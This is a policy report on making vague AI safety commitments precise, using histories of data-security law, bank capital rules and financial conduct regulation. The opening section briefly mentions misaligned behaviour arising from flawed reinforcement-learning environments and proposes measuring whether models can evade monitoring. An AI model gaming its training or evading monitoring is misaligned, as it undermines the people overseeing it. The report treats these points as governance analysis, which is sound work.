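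Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

The measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

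| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a company could change its training in ways that worsen the number but not the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones.

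A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his evidence that flawed training environments at Anthropic contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting a badly chosen proxy could therefore make models more dangerous.

A limit could still be useful. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that openly available models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best openly available models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies, which is far from certain, a perplexity limit could slow progress by up to half. Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite its flaws, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. But they warn that companies would keep discovering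 better algorithms while the limit was in place, and could catch up very quickly once it was lifted.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. These changes would make the rule harder to game but more expensive to apply. In the earlier example, if auditors had to inspect the training code each time, raising the cost per case under the rule from $10,000 to $40,000, the rule would break even after 100 cases instead of 25.

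### Which words to fix first

Someone with time to specify only one or two of a commitment's open words can ask four questions about each.

1. How often will someone have to apply the word, and are the cases alike?
2. Will the answer stay right for long enough to repay the effort of writing it?
3. Could a company satisfy the new wording without reducing the risk?
4. If the word stays open, could a company do something irreversible before anyone decides what it means?

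The fourth question can outweigh the others. People work out much of what a principle requires only after someone has acted, which is too late if a company has published the weights of a dangerous model and thousands of people have downloaded them.

The best word to define first in the Seoul clause on thresholds is "severe". Companies have to apply it whenever they assess a model, and a figure for deaths or financial damage doesn't go out of date when training methods change. xAI had already set such a figure. Defining "intolerable" also requires a probability, but a company can state the highest chance of catastrophe it will accept even if its estimates of the actual chance are rough.

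"Adequately mitigated" is hard to define with a detailed rule, because safeguards change quickly and a company could install a weak version of every item on a list. But the drafter can still set the procedure for judging it, by requiring a named person to sign a written case for the safeguards, and an outside reviewer to read it, before the company releases the model.

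## A worked history from data protection: what counts as appropriate security

Under American and European law, companies are expected to protect personal data with "reasonable" or "appropriate" security. These terms give an engineer as little guidance as "adequately mitigated" does in the Seoul clause. Since the early 2000s, regulators, courts and the payment-card industry have made these requirements much more specific, though nobody planned the process and parts of it went badly.

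### Settlements in place of rules

The main American duty to secure data comes from a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that doesn't mention data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces the ban. The agency first used the part on deception against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2005 it also began to treat poor security as unfair in itself, so a company could be at fault without having promised anything. Under a 1994 amendment, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

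The FTC never wrote a general rule on what security this requires. Instead, it brought complaints against individual companies, nearly all of which settled. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, counted more than 170 privacy-related complaints, of which only one had produced a judicial opinion. Companies had good reasons to settle, since they usually paid nothing and admitted nothing, while a court would probably have deferred to the agency. In most cases, the FTC could impose a fine only if the company later broke the settlement order. An early exception was the data broker ChoicePoint, which paid a $10 million penalty in 2006 because it had also violated a credit-reporting law.

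Solove and Hartzog argue that these settlements worked much like common law, in which judges develop the law one case at a time. Privacy lawyers studied each settlement for clues about the next, and the complaints became more detailed. By 2014 the complaints together listed many inadequate practices, such as storing sensitive data unencrypted, leaving known flaws unrepaired and letting staff use common passwords. In this report's terms, a principle was becoming close to a set of rules.

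But the list mostly covers easy cases. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff wouldn't bring a close case, and that many of the lapses were "egregious by any measure". In Hart's terms, the settlements clarified the core of "unreasonable security" but did little to clarify its disputed margin, so a company with mediocre security could read every complaint and still not know whether it complied.

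FTC commissioner Joshua Wright and his adviser Jan Rybnicek argued in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (Rybnicek and Wright, 2014) that developing the law case by case had failed and that the agency should issue formal guidelines. They were mainly concerned with the law's separate ban on unfair competition, but that ban had developed in a similar way, and a century of cases had not settled what it meant.

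### Whether Wyndham had fair warning

The hotel company Wyndham was one of the few to fight the FTC. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking payment-card details from over 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC sued in 2012. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security practices the law required.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Because the FTC had asked the courts to interpret the statute directly, Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, not of the agency's detailed views. The judges read the statute as calling on companies to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. They accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said a company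 has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it.

On the facts alleged, the case was not borderline. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at all at critical points in its network, and that one hotel's system used "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both user name and password. The judges wrote that the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second break-in.

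The judges also considered what the FTC had published. In its 2007 guidebook for businesses, the FTC had advised against many of the alleged practices without saying that the law required anything in particular. An earlier FTC complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, closely matched the one against Wyndham. The judges thought that the guidebook and the complaint could have helped Wyndham foresee trouble, but they agreed with the company that settlement orders were "of little use" for working out what the law required. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult its complaints and settlements for guidance, the agency couldn't give an example.

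So the ruling only partly supports Solove and Hartzog. A company can learn from complaints that it is at risk, even if they don't specify exactly what would make it safe. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and the parties settled that December.

### An order too vague to enforce

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had a written security programme that included training, firewalls and network monitoring. But a billing manager's computer ran LimeWire, a music-sharing program, against company policy, and this exposed a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services and later gave the file to the FTC.

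The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case, but in 2016 the commissioners overruled him. They ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data, with safeguards "appropriate" to its size and activities. The order was to last at least twenty years, although LabMD had already stopped operating. The FTC had used similar language in its orders since the early 2000s, but companies had agreed to those orders, so no appeals court had decided whether they were specific enough.

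In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's order because it held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges imagined the FTC asking a court to punish LabMD for leaving out some measure, x. If LabMD's expert testified that a reasonable programme didn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagreed, the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right, so the FTC couldn't prove a violation. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC might return to ask for y and then z, until the judge was in effect running the company. Each violation, or each day of a continuing one, could cost LabMD up to $41,484.

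The ruling left the vague duty itself in place, and the judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was unfair. They suggested that an order to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs might have survived. Together with *Wyndham*, the decision suggests that an American regulator can use a principle to find a company at fault, but needs something closer to a rule when it tells the company what to do. An order to "adequately mitigate" the risks of an AI model could fail for the same reason.

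The FTC changed its orders quickly. It held a hearing in December 2018 and announced seven revised orders the following year. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020), by the head of its consumer protection bureau, lists what was different:

- Companies had to adopt specific safeguards that addressed the failures in the complaint, such as encryption, access controls or yearly staff training.
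- Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, including samples they had taken themselves. The FTC could reject an assessor every two years.
- Boards had to receive the written security programme every year, and a senior officer had to certify compliance to the FTC.

The new orders also kept the requirement for a "comprehensive" programme, and UNC School of Law's *New and improved* discusses whether they would survive another legal challenge. Companies that agree to an order rarely challenge it later.

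Orders have become more detailed since. The web-hosting company GoDaddy must use secure connections for all its application programming interfaces and report thefts of customer data within ten days, according to teiss' *FTC finalizes security order against GoDaddy over data breach failures*. In December 2025, the FTC also proposed an order against Illuminate Education, which it accused of failing to protect the data of more than 10 million students. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025), the company would have to delete personal information it doesn't need and follow a public schedule for how long it keeps the rest. The order would expire after ten years instead of the usual twenty, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*. A shorter term makes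 sense for detailed orders, since the safeguards they list may be outdated after twenty years.

### How private standards filled in the details

Payment-card companies wrote specific security rules long before the FTC's orders became detailed. Visa, Mastercard and three others published the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004. Shops and hotels must follow it under their contracts with banks, which can pass on penalties from the card companies. Its twelve main requirements are broken down into details that an assessor can check, such as the minimum length of a password.

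Lawmakers and regulators then borrowed from the private standard. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS. Wyndham's settlement with the FTC in December 2015 relied on yearly audits against the same standard, so much of what "reasonable" meant for Wyndham came from a contract between companies and banks. But the card companies wrote PCI DSS to reduce card fraud, and a hotel can comply with it while leaving passport numbers unprotected.

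The history of multi-factor authentication shows how the different channels can converge on a specific requirement without any change to the wording of the 1938 ban. This safeguard requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. The CardSystems complaint of 2006 only faulted the company for failing to use strong passwords. In its 2013 complaint against LabMD, the FTC mentioned two-factor authentication as one of several measures the company could have used. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices* reports that by 2025 the FTC was treating the absence of multi-factor authentication at GoDaddy as an unreasonable practice. The FTC ordered the company to require it for all staff and contractors with access to its hosting tools. In March 2025, PCI DSS also began to require it for all access to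 systems that hold card data.

Other advice went out of date. The LabMD complaint also listed regular password changes among common security measures. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance many companies follow, advised against forcing people to change passwords on a schedule, partly because they tend to choose weaker ones. If the FTC had made its 2013 list a binding rule, part of that rule would have been bad advice within four years. PCI DSS did have such a rule, and it kept requiring a change every 90 days for several more years.

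### Europe's duty of appropriate security

In 1995, a European directive required "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the phrase and added factors for judging what is appropriate, including the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article also gives examples, such as encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate". A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

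National regulators then published more specific guidance. In 2022, for example, the French regulator, CNIL, recommended that a password used without other protections have at least 80 bits of entropy, which means an attacker would face about 2⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities. Twelve characters that mix upper and lower case, digits and symbols are enough. The recommendation is not binding, but a company that ignores it will have to justify that decision after a breach.

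The first penalties mostly concerned clear failures. In 2018 the Portuguese regulator fined a hospital €400,000, partly because its computer system had 985 active accounts for doctors but the hospital had only 296 doctors. In larger cases, it was much less clear how big the fine should be. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced plans in July 2019 to fine British Airways and the hotel group Marriott, but the final penalties were far lower than those it first proposed. In 2025 the outsourcing company Capita also received a far lower fine than first proposed, under the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU.

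| Company | Proposed fine | Final fine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.4 million | £20 million (October 2020) | 89% |
| Marriott | £99.2 million | £18.4 million (October 2020) | 81% |
| Capita | £45 million | £14 million (October 2025) | 69% |

The ICO took £4 million off each fine because of the pandemic, which explains only a small part of the first two reductions. The companies also had more than a year to argue their case, and the ICO stopped relying on an unpublished internal scale that tied fines to turnover. Specifying the duty but not the penalty therefore left much to negotiation.

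The British Airways decision made the duty more specific. An attacker used a supplier's login to enter the airline's network, where remote access didn't always require multi-factor authentication, and took the data of more than 400,000 people. The ICO said the airline could have used several available measures without excessive cost or technical difficulty. This reasoning is similar to the comparison of costs and benefits in *Wyndham*.

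In the Marriott case, assessments under a private standard helped the company. Attackers broke into the systems of the hotel chain Starwood in 2014 and still had access when Marriott bought it in 2016. Multi-factor authentication did not cover every account with access to card data, but two PCI DSS assessments had reported that it was in place. The ICO accepted that Marriott had relied on those assessments and did not count this gap against it, though it fined the company for other failures. An AI regulator deciding how much weight to give outside audits might want to consider that an assessor's mistake can excuse the company that hired the assessor.

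### What a breach proves

The leading European judgment came from a hack of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency in 2019, which put the personal data of more than six million people online. One of those people sued the agency for compensation, and the Bulgarian courts asked the EU's Court of Justice how to judge the agency's security. The court answered on 14 December 2023, in case C-340/21, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*.

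The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it. National courts must examine the actual security measures and how well they suited the risks. But the organisation that held the data must prove that its security was appropriate, and it can't avoid paying compensation merely because criminals caused the damage. Fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage if the person affected proves that the fear is well founded.

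The burden of proof could decide the disagreement between experts in *LabMD*. If two equally convincing experts disagree in an American hearing on whether a company broke an order, the FTC loses because it has to prove the violation, whereas in a European claim for compensation the company would lose. The proceedings are of different kinds, and a stricter test is understandable in the American one because it could end in heavy penalties. But the comparison suggests a way to strengthen a vague commitment without defining its vaguest word. The Seoul clause would be more demanding if it required a company to prove its safeguards adequate whenever someone gets around them, even if "adequate" stayed undefined.

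European regulators continue to clarify what counts as appropriate security through the penalties they impose. In January 2026, CNIL fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free a combined €42 million after an attacker reached data on about 24 million subscriber contracts. CNIL criticised, among other things, weak authentication for employees who connected remotely. Regulators in several countries had already been penalising similar failures for years, so a large company had little reason to be surprised.

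### Whether companies changed their conduct

More detailed duties matter only if companies protect data better as a result. The most optimistic evidence comes from *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), for which Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. A 1994 study had found that American companies neglected privacy until an outside threat forced them to react. The nine officers, by contrast, said they had access to senior management, helped design products, and asked what customers would expect, not only what the law required.

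The officers gave much of the credit to the FTC's vague and changing demands. Because they had no fixed list of requirements to follow, they had to anticipate what the agency might object to next, which gave them influence inside their companies. They also credited state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. In their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They found that privacy was most deeply built into business decisions in the United States and Germany, whose laws are very different. Officers in France and Spain more often focused on formal legal requirements, such as registering databases with the regulator.

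These findings support Braithwaite's case for principles, though they come from interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn how officers understand their work and what gives them influence, but they can't establish how often a company loses data. Leading officers may also describe their own programmes generously, and a sample of nine leaders is weak evidence about the average company.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman had developed a more pessimistic account from American employment law. When a law is vague, she argued, companies respond with visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies and complaint offices. Companies copy these structures from one another, whether or not they reduce discrimination. Judges then begin to treat the structures as evidence that a company obeyed the law, so companies end up shaping the law that applies to them. Symbolic compliance means policies,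 officers and paperwork that signal obedience without changing the conduct the law targets.

Edelman and her colleagues tested the last step of this theory in 2011, using about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to defer to such structures without examining whether they worked. Counting opinions can reveal a trend in what judges accept, which interviews with companies can't. But most disputes never reach a written opinion, and judicial deference doesn't prove that a particular company's policies were ineffective.

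Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, applied the theory to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and others who build technology products, and few of them described the deep attention to privacy that privacy officers had described to Bamberger and Mulligan. Many engineers rarely dealt with the privacy team and made decisions about personal data themselves. His interviews were not a random sample either. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that assessments, privacy officers and paper trails had become substitutes for protecting people. Both accounts could be accurate if privacy officers gained influence at the top of their companies while engineers' daily work changed little.

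Facebook is an example of what worried Edelman. A 2012 settlement required it to have outside assessors review its privacy programme every two years. In the assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017, the accounting firm PwC judged the company's privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC's later demand that assessors identify their evidence addresses part of this problem. But yearly board presentations and signed certificates are the kind of structure Edelman warned about, and whether they help depends on the security work behind them.

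Measuring harm would be more direct, but there are few good studies of it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted notification laws, which they did at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. This is better evidence of cause and effect than interviews can provide, but it concerns a fairly precise duty to notify people, not the vague duty of reasonable security.

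Smith cited a larger figure in support of the FTC's new orders, saying that breaches were 35% less likely at companies whose security chief belongs to top management and has access to the board. The study he quotes is about reported breaches and information technology executives, rather than all breaches and security chiefs. Companies that promote such executives may also differ from others in many ways, so we can't assume the orders will produce the same reduction.

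People drafting AI commitments can most safely conclude that vague duties can give people inside companies more influence, but that having officers and documents is weak evidence of safer conduct. A stronger test would be what engineers do or what happens when an outsider attacks the system.

### From duty to judgment

| Step | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 1938: ban on unfair or deceptive practices; from 2005, the FTC treats poor security as unfair | 1995: directive requires "appropriate" measures; 25 May 2018: GDPR applies |
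| Guidance | 2007: FTC guidebook for businesses | 2022: CNIL recommends 80 bits of entropy for passwords |
| First penalty | 2006: ChoicePoint pays $10 million, under a credit-reporting law | 2018: Portuguese hospital fined €400,000 under the GDPR |
| Leading judgment | 24 August 2015: *Wyndham*, on fair notice; 6 June 2018: *LabMD*, on vague orders | 14 December 2023: C-340/21, on breaches and the burden of proof |
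| Recent detail | 2025: GoDaddy order requires multi-factor authentication | January 2026: Free Mobile and Free fined €42 million, partly over weak authentication |

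## Worked histories from finance: enough capital, fair treatment and sound controls

Financial regulators have had to spell out duties at least as vague as "appropriate" security. Banks must hold adequate capital, and an international committee wrote a formula for it. Firms must treat their customers fairly, and guidance and lawsuits settled much of what that means. Listed companies must keep sound internal controls, and an auditing standard settled much of what those require. All three efforts went badly wrong at some point.

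### Bank capital: from "adequate" to 8%

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive larger losses. Regulators used to decide case by case whether a bank had adequate capital, which made their orders hard to defend. In 1983, an American appeals court threw out an order that the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, hold at least 7% capital, because the regulator had not shown that this bank needed that much. Later that year, Congress told regulators to set minimum capital levels but let them choose the numbers.

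A country that set a strict minimum alone would have handicapped its own banks against foreign rivals. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors formed after a German bank failed in 1974, therefore negotiated a common one. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, requires capital of at least 8% of "risk-weighted" assets:

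capital needed = 8% × risk weight × amount.

For holdings of 100 million, the sums are:

| Holding | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 100% | 8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 4 million |
| Rich-country government debt | 0% | 0 |

"Rich-country" here mostly meant belonging to the OECD, a group of developed economies. The accord also defined capital and required at least half of it to be shareholders' money and published reserves. Banks had to reach a capital ratio of 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992.

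The committee's decisions have no legal force, so its members had to write the accord into their own rules, which American regulators did in 1989. From December 1992, American law also restricted the activities of banks that fell below the minimum. By September 1993, according to the Basel Committee's own history, all the large international banks in its member countries complied. A working paper for the committee later found that the average capital ratio at major banks had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It could not establish how much of the rise was due to the accord, but the rise at least coincided with the introduction of a numerical minimum and a deadline for meeting it.

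### How banks gamed the weights

The committee had kept the weights "as simple as possible" and admitted that they involved broad-brush judgements. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to the safest company in the country as for a loan to a struggling one. Banks could therefore improve their returns by selling their safest loans, which earned little interest, and keeping the risky ones. This increased their risk without changing their capital ratios.

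Credit lines offered an even easier way to avoid holding capital. If a bank promised a company 100 million for two years, half of the unused promise counted as a loan under the accord, so the bank needed 4 million of capital. If the promise lasted a year or less, it needed none. Banks began to sell 364-day credit lines, which they could renew each year.

Banks also repackaged loans. From 2002, American rules gave a 20% weight to securities with the top credit ratings, including those backed by mortgages. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million in mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of highly rated securities. The lower requirement can be reasonable, because other investors take the first losses on the underlying mortgages. But it relies on the ratings being right, and in 2007 and 2008 many turned out to be badly wrong.

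The zero weight for government debt had a similar weakness. OECD membership was easy to check but was weak evidence that a government would repay. Greece was a member, and European rules let banks hold its bonds with no capital against them. In 2012, private investors lost more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

### Letting banks use their own models

Supervisors responded by making the measure more detailed. In 1996, they allowed banks to use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses. Basel II, which the committee published in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended this to ordinary loans. With their supervisor's approval, banks could estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight.

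The formula included a stated probability of failure, which nearly every AI safety framework lacks. The committee calibrated it so that a bank's losses would exceed its capital on average once in a thousand years. But that probability was only as accurate as the estimates that banks put into the formula. For a typical corporate loan of 100 million, a bank that estimated a 1% yearly chance of default needed about 7.4 million of capital, while a bank that estimated 0.1% needed only about 2.4 million.

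A bank with 500 similar borrowers would expect five defaults a year at the higher rate and one every two years at the lower. After enough years, it could tell the two rates apart, provided the future resembled the past. The estimates were much less reliable for types of loan that had rarely defaulted, and for any loan if the records came from a boom.

In June 2007, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock got approval to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. According to *The Run on the Rock* (2008), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, this cut the risk weight on its home mortgages from 50% to 15%. The capital needed for £100 million of mortgages fell from £4 million to £1.2 million. Northern Rock treated the difference as surplus and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend in July. In September, its customers queued to withdraw their savings,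 and the government took it over in February 2008.

The run on Northern Rock happened because investors stopped providing the short-term loans it relied on, not because of bad mortgages. The capital formula didn't measure the danger of relying on such loans. Most American banks were still using rules based on the 1988 accord, so the wider crisis cannot be blamed on Basel II alone. The Basel Committee concluded that banks had entered the crisis with too much borrowing and too little cash in reserve, and that many people had stopped believing the ratios banks reported.

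In 2013, the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. For a bank with a 10% capital ratio, differences in judgement alone could move its reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The banks and their supervisors could all believe they were applying the same rule correctly.

### Basel III and the floor on models

The committee agreed on Basel III in 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Seoul that November. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from the equivalent of 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. Banks also had to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, which addressed the kind of problem that had brought down Northern Rock.

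A separate "leverage ratio" ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3% of everything a bank holds, so 100 million of government debt needs 3 million of capital instead of none. This ratio is cruder than the risk-weighted ratio but harder to game by reclassifying assets, and a bank must satisfy both.

In 2017, the committee added the "output floor", which limits how much banks can gain from using their own models. As Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* explains, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Suppose a bank held only corporate loans with a standard weight of 100%, and its model put the weight at 30%. For each 100 million of loans, the bank would need 2.4 million of capital under its model alone, but 5.8 million with the floor. The bank still gains something from measuring its risks well, but an over-optimistic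 model can do less damage.

AI companies could use this design for the Seoul clause. A company could relax its safeguards when its own tests look good, but never below an agreed minimum set by a simple external test.

### Where Basel III stands in 2026

Sixteen years after the Seoul summit, countries have still not finished implementing Basel III, and measures of their progress depend on what is counted. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. But only about a third had fully implemented all the revised standards, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. In March 2026, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly.

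The European Union has applied most of the reforms since January 2025. But it has repeatedly delayed the rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027 (A&O Shearman, *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks*, 2026). In June 2026, the European Commission (2026) also adopted temporary relief from those rules, partly to gain time to see what other major jurisdictions would do. The UK's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, a year later than planned, except those on banks' own models of trading risk, which follow in 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes the one-year delay to uncertainty about other countries' timing and to concerns about competitiveness and growth.

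Much of that uncertainty concerned the United States. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, from EconoTimes, reports that a 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the banks it affected, and that a 2024 version would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision announced new proposals that would together slightly lower the largest banks' requirements (Bowman, 2026, *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*). She argued that excessive requirements restrict lending and push it towards less regulated companies. In June, large banks lobbied for further changes. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that on 1 December she told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

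Banks are still finding ways around capital requirements. The largest must hold extra capital based partly on the size of their activities at year-end, so they have a reason to shrink briefly each December. The Basel Committee (2026) finalised measures against this "window dressing" in October, and the American proposal would use daily or monthly averages for some of the figures. An AI company that knows when an evaluator will visit could similarly tighten its safeguards just for the visit, which is an argument for testing them at unannounced times.

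### Treating customers fairly

Since December 2001, a British firm selling financial products has had to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which wrote this principle, also issued detailed rules on particular products. In 2006, it described six outcomes that fair treatment should produce, such as clear information for customers and no unreasonable barriers when they complain or switch provider. Firms had until December 2008 to show that they were delivering these outcomes.

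Meanwhile, banks and other lenders were mis-selling payment protection insurance (PPI), which was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after an illness or the loss of a job. They sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. Some customers could never have claimed because they were self-employed or already ill, and others did not know that the insurance was optional.

The FSA had warning in 2005, when the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about PPI, and it began fining sellers the next year. But an early fine, on Regency Mortgage Corporation, was only £56,000, and even the £7 million that Alliance & Leicester paid in 2008 was small compared with what large banks could earn from PPI. Many firms found it profitable to break the principle and the detailed rules, even with a supervisor in place.

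In August 2010, the FSA published rules and guidance on how firms should handle PPI complaints. It told firms to take the principles into account when deciding whether to compensate a customer, and listed common failings in past sales. The British Bankers' Association went to court, arguing that customers had no right to sue over a breach of the principles, so the principles could not create a duty to pay them. It also argued that where detailed rules already covered a sale, the FSA could not use a general principle to demand more.

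The High Court rejected both arguments in *British Bankers Association v FSA* on 20 April 2011. The judge described the principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". Firms always had to comply with the principles, and following the detailed rules was not a complete defence. Customers could not sue over the principles, but the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, could consider them when deciding what was fair and reasonable. A commitment that mentions no consequences may therefore still have serious ones if another body can use it to award compensation.

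The banks' objection had some merit. They had asked the FSA what to do, received rules, and then learned that following the rules was not enough. Wyndham's complaint about fair warning was similar, and so was the answer to it. A bank hardly needed a detailed rule to know that it should not sell someone insurance they could never use. The objection is stronger in borderline cases, where an honest firm might reasonably have thought that following the rules was enough.

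Lloyds Banking Group withdrew from the case two weeks after the judgment and set aside £3.2 billion for compensation. The association then decided not to appeal. Firms paid £38.3 billion in redress between January 2011 and December 2019.

Another lawsuit led the regulator to set a precise threshold for undisclosed commission. Susan Plevin had paid £5,780 for PPI on a loan without being told that 71.8% of this was commission. The insurance rules didn't require the lender to tell her, but in 2014 the Supreme Court held that her relationship with the lender was unfair under consumer credit law. The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), then told firms to presume unfairness if they had failed to disclose commission above 50%, and to refund the excess. On a policy like Plevin's, the refund was about £1,260 plus interest. The 50% threshold made millions of complaints easier to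 settle, but the FCA set it in 2017, long after the sales.

### The Consumer Duty

The FCA concluded that firms needed a more demanding principle. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect on 31 July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". "Good" is no more precise than "fairly", but the rules beneath it require much more of firms. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, check that a product's price is reasonable for what the customer gets, and monitor what happens to customers. The board must review the results every year.

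Under the older approach, a firm could cite its procedures for selling a product. The FCA can now ask whether customers benefited from the product. The yearly report to the board could still become symbolic compliance, but this is less likely if the FCA compares the report with complaints, prices and claims.

A case from the Duty's first year suggests how this could work. Guaranteed asset protection insurance covers the difference between what a driver owes on a stolen or wrecked car and what an ordinary insurer pays. The FCA found that insurers were paying out only 6% of premiums in claims. It challenged them in September 2023, and by February 2024, firms with about 80% of the market had agreed to pause sales. Insurance rules already required fair value, so the Duty doesn't fully explain the pause. But the FCA could act on the payout figure within months, without first proving that any particular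 sale was unfair.

### Internal controls and the first auditing standard

Internal controls are the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching a company's accounts. For example, the person who approves a payment should not also record it. American law has required listed companies to keep sufficient accounting controls since 1977. In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments* (1983), a federal judge found that a coin dealer with almost no control over its inventory had broken this law. But he acknowledged that the law contained no specific standards, and that knowledgeable people could reach completely different conclusions about the same controls.

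After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess every year whether their company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and requires the company's auditor to check that assessment. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for auditors and inspects their work. Congress did not define "effective", so the PCAOB's first standard on these controls largely determined what companies had to do.

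The PCAOB adopted that standard, known as AS 2, in March 2004. Auditors had to examine the company's controls and give an opinion on its managers' assessment of them. Every year, they had to trace each major type of transaction through the company's systems, with little freedom to rely on work by the company's own staff. Auditors risked punishment if they missed a serious weakness, while their clients paid for any unnecessary tests, so many auditors tested far more than they needed to.

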